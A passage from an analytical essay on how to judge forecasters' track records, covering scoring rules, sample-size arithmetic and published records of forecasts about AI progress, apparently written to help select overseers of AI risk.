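Say one candidate has answered only questions about unlikely events, such as whether a particular chief executive will resign this month. About 5% of these events happen, and the candidate says 5% every time. The Brier score is 0.0475, which looks more than three times as good as the 0.16 of the skilled candidate above. But it is exactly equal to the difficulty of the questions, and the candidate has shown no ability to tell one event from another. (This is why Mandel and Barnes compared the Canadian analysts' score with the score for giving every event the same probability.)

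Gneiting and Raftery (2005) say in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, and that any other comparison needs considerable care. MacKay says there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments in which events happened at different rates.

Timing causes a second problem, because questions usually get easier as their resolution date approaches. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that the usual Brier average starts with a person's first forecast, so people can improve their scores by waiting for better information. Some researchers fill in the missing early days with the group's average forecast, but that average also tends to improve, so people can still score better by waiting.

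Schuler and colleagues prefer to give errors more weight the closer a question is to being resolved, because they consider late mistakes less excusable. They tested this weighting on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year tournament. It changed which forecasters scored well, and they concluded that the kind of training and teamwork that helped in the Good Judgment Project may not improve foresight as they define it. Their weighting seems a poor fit for overseers, though, since a director who sees a danger six months ahead is more useful than one who sees it the week before. A committee could avoid having to weight errors by timing if it compared only forecasts made on the same day.

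The best remedy is to ask all the candidates the same questions at the same time. When a committee has to rely on existing records, it can compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's, taking the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people as the crowd's forecast. Metaculus uses a logarithmic "peer score", which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives as 100 times the difference between the logarithm of a person's probability for what happened and the logarithm of the geometric mean of the other forecasters' probabilities. A person who gave 60% to something that happened, when the others averaged 40%, gets 100 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 41 points. Both scores depend on who else made forecasts, so a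 person can get the same score by beating beginners as by beating experts.

Another remedy is to estimate each question's difficulty and adjust for it. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting systems, subtracts the question's difficulty from the Brier score and adds back the average difficulty. If the average difficulty is 0.15, a score of 0.20 on a hard question rated 0.30 becomes 0.05, while a score of 0.04 on an easy question rated 0.02 becomes 0.17. The forecaster with the higher, and therefore worse, raw score has the better adjusted score.

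*Item response theory*, which examiners use to mark school tests, estimates a question's difficulty, how well the question separates strong from weak candidates, and each candidate's ability, all from the same answers. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, fitted such a model to 1,194 forecasters and report that its ability estimates predicted accuracy on other questions well. But these models need many people who answered overlapping sets of questions, so they are little help in comparing two candidates whose records share no questions.

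The last remedy is a *baseline*, a simple rule that a skilled forecaster should beat. The usual *skill score* is the share of the baseline's penalty that the forecaster avoids. The candidate who scored 0.16 where the baseline scored 0.25 has a skill score of 36%, and the one who always said 5% has a skill score of zero. The baseline must not be too easy to beat. On a question about next year's benchmark results, the committee should compare the candidate with someone who extended last year's trend, not with someone who always said 50%.

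Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the score they are based on is. For the Brier skill score, the advantage from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of questions grows.

### How many questions it takes

Even when two forecasters answer the same questions under a proper scoring rule, the better one can lose by chance. The number of questions needed to tell skill from luck depends on the size of the gap between their scores and how much that gap varies from question to question.

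Imagine an ideal forecaster who always knows the true chance q, and a candidate who always reports p. On any one question, the candidate's Brier penalty minus the ideal forecaster's is

(p − x)² − (q − x)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2x)

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average x equals q, so the average gap is (p − q)². The standard deviation of x is √(q(1 − q)), so the standard deviation of the gap is 2|p − q|√(q(1 − q)). Over N independent questions, the standard error of the average gap, meaning the typical size of the luck left in it, is that figure divided by √N. Setting the average gap equal to two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives

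N = 16q(1 − q) / (p − q)²

If the true chance is always 70% and the candidate always says 90%, N is 16 × 0.21 / 0.04, or 84. This candidate's error is large, since events they give a 10% chance of failing actually fail 30% of the time. If the candidate always says 80% instead, N rises to 336, because halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed.

On a single question, the candidate who said 90% beats the ideal forecaster by 0.08 if the event happens and loses by 0.32 if it doesn't. The candidate therefore comes out ahead overall whenever more than 80% of the events happen. Over 20 questions, this occurs about 11% of the time, and the two tie another 13% of the time.

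With 84 questions, the expected gap is two standard errors, so the observed gap will fall short of that about half the time. A committee would need about 170 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

Real forecasters are too high on some questions and too low on others, and simulations that include such errors give similar results. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by a Metaculus employee, drew true probabilities at random and compared a perfect forecaster with several whose forecasts contained random errors. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the difference was statistically significant less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, the perfect forecaster lost to the worst one about 8% of the time and to one with half as much error about 24% of the time. A reader objected that if 100 questions can't show which of two forecasters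 is better, the difference may not matter much. The author replied that being off by about ten percentage points does matter, which seems right for somebody deciding whether to release a model.

In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post about a shorter test of forecasting ability, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project also puts the requirement at around 100 questions and recalls that building up such a record took nine months. Fifteen answers were enough in the analysis by Mellers and colleagues because it compared groups of 100 people, which averages out most individual luck.

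Long shortlists make it harder to tell skill from luck. If 20 candidates were equally skilled, the luckiest would typically score nearly two standard errors better than their average, and a committee that picked the top score would think it had found somebody exceptional. A committee can make the same mistake if it keeps checking two candidates' running scores and stops as soon as one is two standard errors ahead.

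### Questions that share an answer

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. A candidate might have answered 84 questions in one year about benchmark results, company revenues, data centres and model releases. If progress was faster than most people expected, a candidate who always expects fast progress will have scored well on most of them, and the record will mainly show that this person was right about one thing, the pace of progress that year.

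Suppose the score gaps on any two of the questions have a slight correlation of 0.1. N questions then carry as much information as N / (1 + 0.1(N − 1)) independent ones, which is about 9 for 84 questions. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed 10. For a thousand questions, it would be 9.9.

Spreading the questions across unrelated groups helps a lot. If the 84 questions fall into 12 groups of seven, and the correlation of 0.1 applies only within each group, they provide about as much information as 52 independent questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists independent outcomes among the main qualities of a good question set. It also lists a suitable level of difficulty, since questions that everyone gets right don't show who is better.

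*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. Someone in 2023 forecasting US politics in 2025 could pick a winner of the presidential election and answer every other question as if that person had won. If the election odds are even, this gives a 50% chance of an excellent record and a 50% chance of a terrible one. A calibrated forecaster would be much less likely to come top. Some people will do this out of sincere conviction, and their scores will look the same as those of people who do it on purpose. A committee that sees an outstanding record should therefore ask how many separate things the person was right about.

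### Rare disasters

The number of questions needed becomes impractically large for the events that matter most to an overseer. If the true chance of each event is 1% and the candidate says 0.1%, the formula gives 16 × 0.0099 / 0.009², or about 1,960 independent questions. Understating the risk tenfold in this way worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.000081 per question. Saying 90% when the true chance is 70% worsens it by nearly 500 times as much.

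The logarithmic score does better because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. When one of these 1% events happens, the candidate scores 2.303 worse than the ideal forecaster, and when it doesn't, the candidate scores 0.009 better. The average gap is 0.0141 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.230, so it reaches two standard errors after 4 × (0.230 / 0.0141)² questions, or about 1,070. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

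| True chance | Candidate says | Questions needed, Brier | Questions needed, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 84 | 65 |
| 70% | 80% | 336 | 308 |
| 10% | 5% | 576 | 471 |
| 1% | 0.1% | about 1,960 | about 1,070 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | about 19,700 | about 10,800 |

Nobody has a record of a thousand independent questions about disasters that each have a 1% chance of happening. A record of 100 is more realistic, and there is a 37% chance that none of those 100 disasters happens. If none does, the candidate who said 0.1% beats the ideal forecaster on both scores.

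The scores also penalize overestimates and underestimates very differently. A candidate who says 10% when the truth is 1% is wrong by the same factor as one who says 0.1%, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.0081, a hundred times greater. Under the logarithmic score it is about five times greater. A committee that ranks people by Brier score on unlikely events will therefore mark down those who overestimate the risk and barely penalize those who underestimate it. That might be reasonable for many jobs, since false alarms are expensive. But overseers of AI risk are there partly to prevent disasters that other people dismiss, so for them the larger penalty seems to fall on the wrong error.

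MacKay discusses a score designed for earthquakes. The forecaster receives a payment equal to the probability they gave to *no* earthquake, minus a logarithmic penalty if one happens. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten would reduce the usual payment by almost a tenth, but would greatly reduce the loss in an earthquake. This score is proper and might encourage forecasters to think harder about small probabilities. It would still need about 1,070 questions to catch the candidate who says 0.1% instead of 1%, because disasters are too rare to provide much evidence, whichever score is used. A good record on ordinary questions is evidence of general skill, but very weak evidence about whether someone's "one in a thousand" should have been "one in a hundred".

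### When a record overtakes other signs of skill

Many good candidates for a board will have no forecasting record. A committee would want to know how much psychological tests can reveal about them, and how soon a new record becomes more useful than the tests. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) examines both questions using a later IARPA tournament, which ran for two seasons.

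The first season, in 2018, had 188 questions about world events, open for 68 days on average. The main analysis covered 326 volunteers who had made at least five forecasts. Before starting, they had spent about 51 minutes on tests of reasoning and numeracy, questionnaires about how they think, and a 50-question political quiz in which they also stated their confidence in each answer. The second season had 398 questions. Its 547 participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and took a shorter set of tests.

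These measures, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between people in the first season and 11% in the second. Scores on the political quiz correlated only weakly with accuracy, at about 0.1. Overconfidence in the quiz was a slightly better predictor, at around −0.14. Education was the strongest single predictor among the volunteers, which supports the use of credentials, but it predicted nothing among the paid workers. Himmelstein and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because only 11% of the paid workers had a degree. Education might be just as uninformative for a board shortlist, where nearly everyone would be highly educated.

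The researchers then recalculated each person's past performance as more questions resolved, and measured how well all the information they had about that person predicted accuracy on later questions. The tests were useful at the start, but once 20 questions had resolved, past performance was a stronger predictor than the tests in both seasons. In the first season, the number of forecasts people had made, which partly reflects how often they updated their views, mattered most initially. Past accuracy became the best predictor only after 40 questions.

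After 80 questions in the first season, the best model explained 57% of the differences between people. It used item response theory to allow for the difficulty of questions and the timing of forecasts. A simpler adjustment for both explained 41%, and one that ignored timing explained 34%. The gap narrowed when the researchers tested their predictions on a final set of questions that the models had not seen:

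| What the prediction used | Correlation with later accuracy, volunteers | Correlation with later accuracy, paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and personal details | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance, no allowance for timing | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Past performance, simple allowance for timing | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Past performance, item response theory | 0.41 | 0.55 |

So a committee gains from allowing for difficulty and timing, but can probably do without the most elaborate method.

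The threshold of 20 questions is much lower than the 84 or more derived above because it is only the point at which records predict better than tests across hundreds of people, and the tests don't predict very well. Even for this purpose, 20 may be too few. On a measure that penalises extra complexity, past performance didn't clearly improve the first season's predictions until 60 questions had resolved.

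A good record also overstates how well someone will do next. Among the volunteers, accuracy on the first half of the questions correlated at about 0.4 with accuracy on the second half. A candidate who was one standard deviation better than average in the first half could therefore expect to be only about 0.4 standard deviations better in the second. Among the paid workers, who answered many more questions each, the correlation was between 0.54 and 0.66, depending on the method.

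The questions in both seasons were geopolitical and sometimes obscure, and the forecasters probably knew little about most of the subjects beforehand. Himmelstein and colleagues suspect that past performance would be even more informative in fields where forecasters have expertise, but they did not test this. If they are right, a committee choosing between machine-learning researchers could learn more from their forecasting records than these results suggest.

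## How forecasters have done on AI questions

Forecasting records on AI questions are shorter and newer than those on world politics, and a committee that wants to use them can draw on only a few tournaments, surveys and published predictions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The main comparison of superforecasters and specialists on AI comes from a tournament run between June and October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and similar threats. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October,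 a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and this was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

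Individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, though, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both baselines. Even so, a director who can't beat these baselines on such questions has not shown much foresight.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, enough to move a forecaster from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat a forecast that extended the past trend.

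The groups scored equally overall but differed on AI. The institute calculated the probability each group had given to the progress that occurred on three benchmarks and in one competition, the International Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

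| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' probabilities would give a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' would give 0.58, where lower is better. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups did worse than always saying 50%, which would give 0.25.

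It is hard to tell how much of the experts' lead came from knowledge. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the AI specialists generally expected AI milestones somewhat sooner than other participants did, and assigned higher probabilities to very large economic effects. That outlook alone would have put them ahead on all four outcomes in the table.

Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The superforecasters expected less change than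 the experts did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The tournament's organisers also wanted to know whether the participants who made accurate short-term forecasts agreed with each other about the long term. If the most accurate participants had all thought an AI catastrophe likely, or all thought it unlikely, that would have been a reason to take their view more seriously.

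The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks, none of them statistically significant. It also split the forecasters into quarters by accuracy and found no consistent pattern in each quarter's median estimates of risk by 2100. It concluded that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

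A weak relationship between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk could still exist. With 169 people, a correlation needs to be about 0.15 to reach the usual threshold for significance. Luck also has a large effect on an accuracy score based on 38 questions, which pulls correlations towards zero. If the score were only as repeatable as the volunteers' scores in Himmelstein's study, where the two halves of a record correlated at about 0.4, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.2 × √0.4, or 0.13. The institute would probably have missed a relationship that weak, but would have been much less likely to miss a strong one.

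Given this result, a nominating committee may find that two candidates with equally good records disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and it can't tell from their scores which of them is right. But a committee that selects for accuracy is unlikely to fill its board with optimists or pessimists by accident, at least if its candidates resemble the tournament's participants.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Until then, committees have to rely on substitutes for long-run outcomes.

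### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The tournament's participants mostly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Respondents to a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, had very different expectations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Of these, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The group was not typical of AI researchers, and even less typical of company directors,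 but many people who apply to oversee AI risk hold similar views.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
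| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and reasonably close on OSWorld. It was 20 points too low on Cybench and seven too high on SWE-bench Verified. It also overestimated public concern about technology threefold and underestimated revenue by about half.

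The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Combining the two groups offset their errors, so the overall forecast looked excellent.

Respondents' written rationales help explain the other errors. Some who did badly on Cybench had called the benchmark hard without extending its existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because strong results on hacking tasks would attract scrutiny. Many assumed revenue would double or triple each year. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew nearly fivefold.

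AI Digest also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, a subject much closer to an overseer's work. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, 65% that the model autonomy level would do the same, and 30% that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

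About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of these ranges did. Respondents therefore looked well calibrated overall, but they were too cautious about SWE-bench Verified, a familiar benchmark, where 87% of ranges contained the answer, and much too confident about revenue, where only 58% did. A candidate's overall calibration can hide similar differences between topics.

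Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. On the five benchmarks, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second averaged 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), so a year of benchmark results gave little evidence about which group was right about the longer term.

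One reason is that people with long timelines don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. An important part of their disagreement is how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly without either having to change his mind about when it will arrive.

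### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, along with members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts disagree widely. Across all questions, differences between experts account for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. The median expert's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how accurate any particular panel member is.

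The early results suggest that the median expert still underestimates how well AI will do on benchmarks. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

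A reader pointed out under the post that the test set had only 15 programming problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems, so an error that looks like five years of progress was a difference of three problems. This doesn't excuse the forecast, but a committee should check how large a test was before judging anyone by it.

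The panel's next big benchmark test was on METR's "time horizon". METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, defines this as the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

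The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. In under three weeks, one new model had accounted for most of the predicted growth, with more than seven months left in the year. The forecast could still be right, but only if progress almost stopped.

The same survey asked when an AI system would outperform the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100 and, if so, expected it by 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, so their caution about AI doesn't seem to be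 permanent.

Questions that depend on what a panel will later agree on are easy to misreport. Readers found an error in the treatment of one such question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised the post and the underlying report. Anyone who had scored panellists from the original version might have scored them on a claim they hadn't made.

### Grading *AI 2027*

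The forecasts in *AI 2027* were much bolder than the panel's. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a detailed story of how AI might develop, with dates and numbers. In the story, AI systems automate coding and then become superintelligent during 2027.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the project's own forecasts for 2025. It converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. The overall pace was about 65%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

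The 65% figure depends heavily on how the project averaged its results. The project sensibly grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Averaging the individual predictions gives a pace of 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the story's 2027 events would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, at 84% they would finish around mid-2028, a year earlier.

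Two of the individual grades are just as sensitive to how they are calculated. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central version of the project's forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace on the project's original graph, which contained an error. The other grade is for the prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explains that its starting estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools. The project lowered that estimate when it graded itself, which made the prediction look worse even though the project's estimate of the speed-up at the end of 2025 was close to the story's original starting point.

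The non-numerical predictions were even looser. The project judged most of them to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. One reader complained that the story never specified how often "frequently updated" models would be updated. Another, commenting on a second copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, noted that people can rigorously grade predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to select overseers, because overseers will have to judge claims like that.

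*AI 2027* was also a single story without a probability for each event, so it can't be used to compute a Brier score or judge whether its authors are calibrated. It is better evidence of whether they expected AI to progress faster or slower than it did, and for 2025 they expected faster progress on most of the numbers. They lengthened their timelines over that year, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that they have since shortened them slightly.

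Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the *AI 2027* scenario was off by more than its authors admit. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research work than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would suggest. He also thinks this gap is growing. If he is right, some forecasters have accurately predicted benchmark results that are a poor guide to how well AI does real research work.

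### Rebuilding a record from public statements

Most board candidates will never have entered a tournament or answered one of these surveys, but many will have given interviews or written essays about AI's future. A grader can turn those statements into a record without Forethought's software by extracting, dating, judging and scoring the predictions in them. Arb, the consultancy for which Leech and Yagudin wrote their review, did this in *Scoring the Big Three* for predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

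Predictions are easiest to extract when the author has labelled them. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the following edition. It leaves the original wording unchanged and gives a reason for each verdict. A grader working from a candidate's interviews has to decide which remarks count as predictions. If the grader collects only the remarks that people still quote, the record will contain too many spectacular successes and failures.

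Imprecise dates make AI forecasts hard to judge, because AI changes quickly and a forecast made before a major result deserves more credit than the same forecast made a month later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) collected researchers' public forecasts of artificial general intelligence and rounded the dates they were made to four points in time to keep its chart readable. Its compiler also had to guess what people's ranges meant and treated them all as 80% intervals.

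The grader's guess about how confident a candidate was in a range can change the score considerably. Suppose a candidate said that human-level AI would arrive "between 2027 and 2033", and it hasn't arrived by the end of 2033. If the grader treats the range as an 80% interval with equal chances on either side, the candidate gave a 90% chance of arrival by then, and the Brier penalty is 0.81. If the candidate meant a 50% interval, the chance was 75% and the penalty is 0.56.

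Judging whether a prediction came true leaves even more room for discretion. The State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Its accuracy is 57% if the partly right predictions get half credit, 48% if they count as misses and 67% if they count as hits. The predictions made in 2025 included two hits, five partly right and three misses, so their accuracy ranges from 20% to 70% depending on how the partly right ones are counted. Its authors grade their own predictions and advise readers to treat the partial verdicts "with appropriate suspicion".

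Some forecasters grade their own predictions without checking the outcomes carefully. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) gives "probably D" to the prediction that a post written mostly by AI would become popular on the forum LessWrong. The author had seen no such post but admitted that he had barely searched for one. Outside graders have less reason to be lenient, but they still have to deal with predictions that haven't resolved. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It counts three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. A prediction that is "on track" can still fail, so a committee shouldn't count it as a success. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria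 later.

Hindsight can also mislead graders about forecasts that nobody can resolve yet. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive by comparing the computing power it might need with the computing power that companies would be able to afford. Her central estimate was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises most of her assumptions but calls the estimate about twenty years too late, because most people in the debate now expect an earlier date. Yet the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still says 2050. Definitions differ, but a grader who took the panel as the standard would mark Cotra's forecast as roughly right, and neither grader would have an actual outcome to compare it with. (Cotra herself had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. She later came third out of 421 in the AI Digest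 survey.)

A forecaster's score needs a baseline for comparison. The State of AI Report argues that most of its predictions were of unlikely events, and that someone who forecast nothing unusual would have scored well. By its own figures, if partial successes count as failures, someone who bet against all 69 predictions would have been right 36 times, or 52% of the time, while the report was right 48% of the time. That 48% is impressive if the events really were unlikely, but it shows no skill if an informed person would have given each of them an even chance. The report didn't publish probabilities for its predictions, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth.

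The report's results by subject still have some value. With half credit allowed, its predictions about products and company behaviour scored 75%, while those on geopolitics and investment each scored 38%, based on only four graded predictions each. Many misses were right about the direction and wrong about the date. In 2018, for example, the authors predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. That forecast fails under strict scoring, but a committee looking for directors who notice dangers early might give it some credit.

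A committee that commissions a record of this kind could have two people grade it separately, without knowing who made the predictions, and count how often they disagree. If the graders' totals differ by more than the gap between two candidates' scores, the committee can't use the record to rank those candidates.

### One shared mistake, or a method that fails

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament may have made a single mistake about the pace of AI that led to wrong answers on several related questions. Or their usual method, which starts from the *base rate* (how often similar events have happened before), may work badly for a technology that keeps doing things for the first time. A committee could overlook a single mistake by a superforecaster with a good record elsewhere, but if the method works badly for AI, the committee would have a reason to discount that record.

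The tournament alone can't settle the matter. Suppose the probabilities in the table above are the chances each group gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred. Over many independent questions, a well-calibrated group's probabilities would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the four questions were independent, such a group would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, only about once in a thousand tries, which would count heavily against the superforecasters. But if all four answers depended entirely on the pace of progress, they would amount to one question, and a result that bad would come up about one time in ten. For the experts' average of 24.6%, the odds are about one in 25 and one in four. The true odds are somewhere in between for both groups, because the four outcomes had a lot in common but weren't identical.

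Later results make it less plausible that forecasters made only a single mistake. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament had already found that forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The expert panel did the same with LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025, after its members had seen three years of surprises. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts for Cybench were too low, even though they expected rapid progress in general. These groups were forecasting parts of the same boom, so their errors are related, but they had plenty of opportunity to learn from earlier errors.

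It is hard to blame base rates for a bad forecast, because forecasters can choose between several. In the 2022 tournament, some participants who expected cheap training runs argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Spending then rose fast. The State of AI Report had predicted a billion-dollar training run within a year and marked that prediction wrong, but spending has risen so much that it now describes the prediction as overtaken by events. Someone who relied on the growth of computing power instead of recent costs would also have been using a base rate.

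Many of the benchmark errors seem to come from expecting growth to slow too soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes an example from early 2026, when a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that the horizons would level off. The next model landed far above the team's curve. Forecasters of solar power have made the same mistake year after year.

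Forecasters who extend a trend can still go wrong by picking the wrong trend. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra's date was too late mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms were improving. She assumed about 30% a year, largely from one paper about an easy image-recognition task, but the real figure at the frontier was nearer 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243. Extending the trend also didn't help much with revenue, which grew much faster than before.

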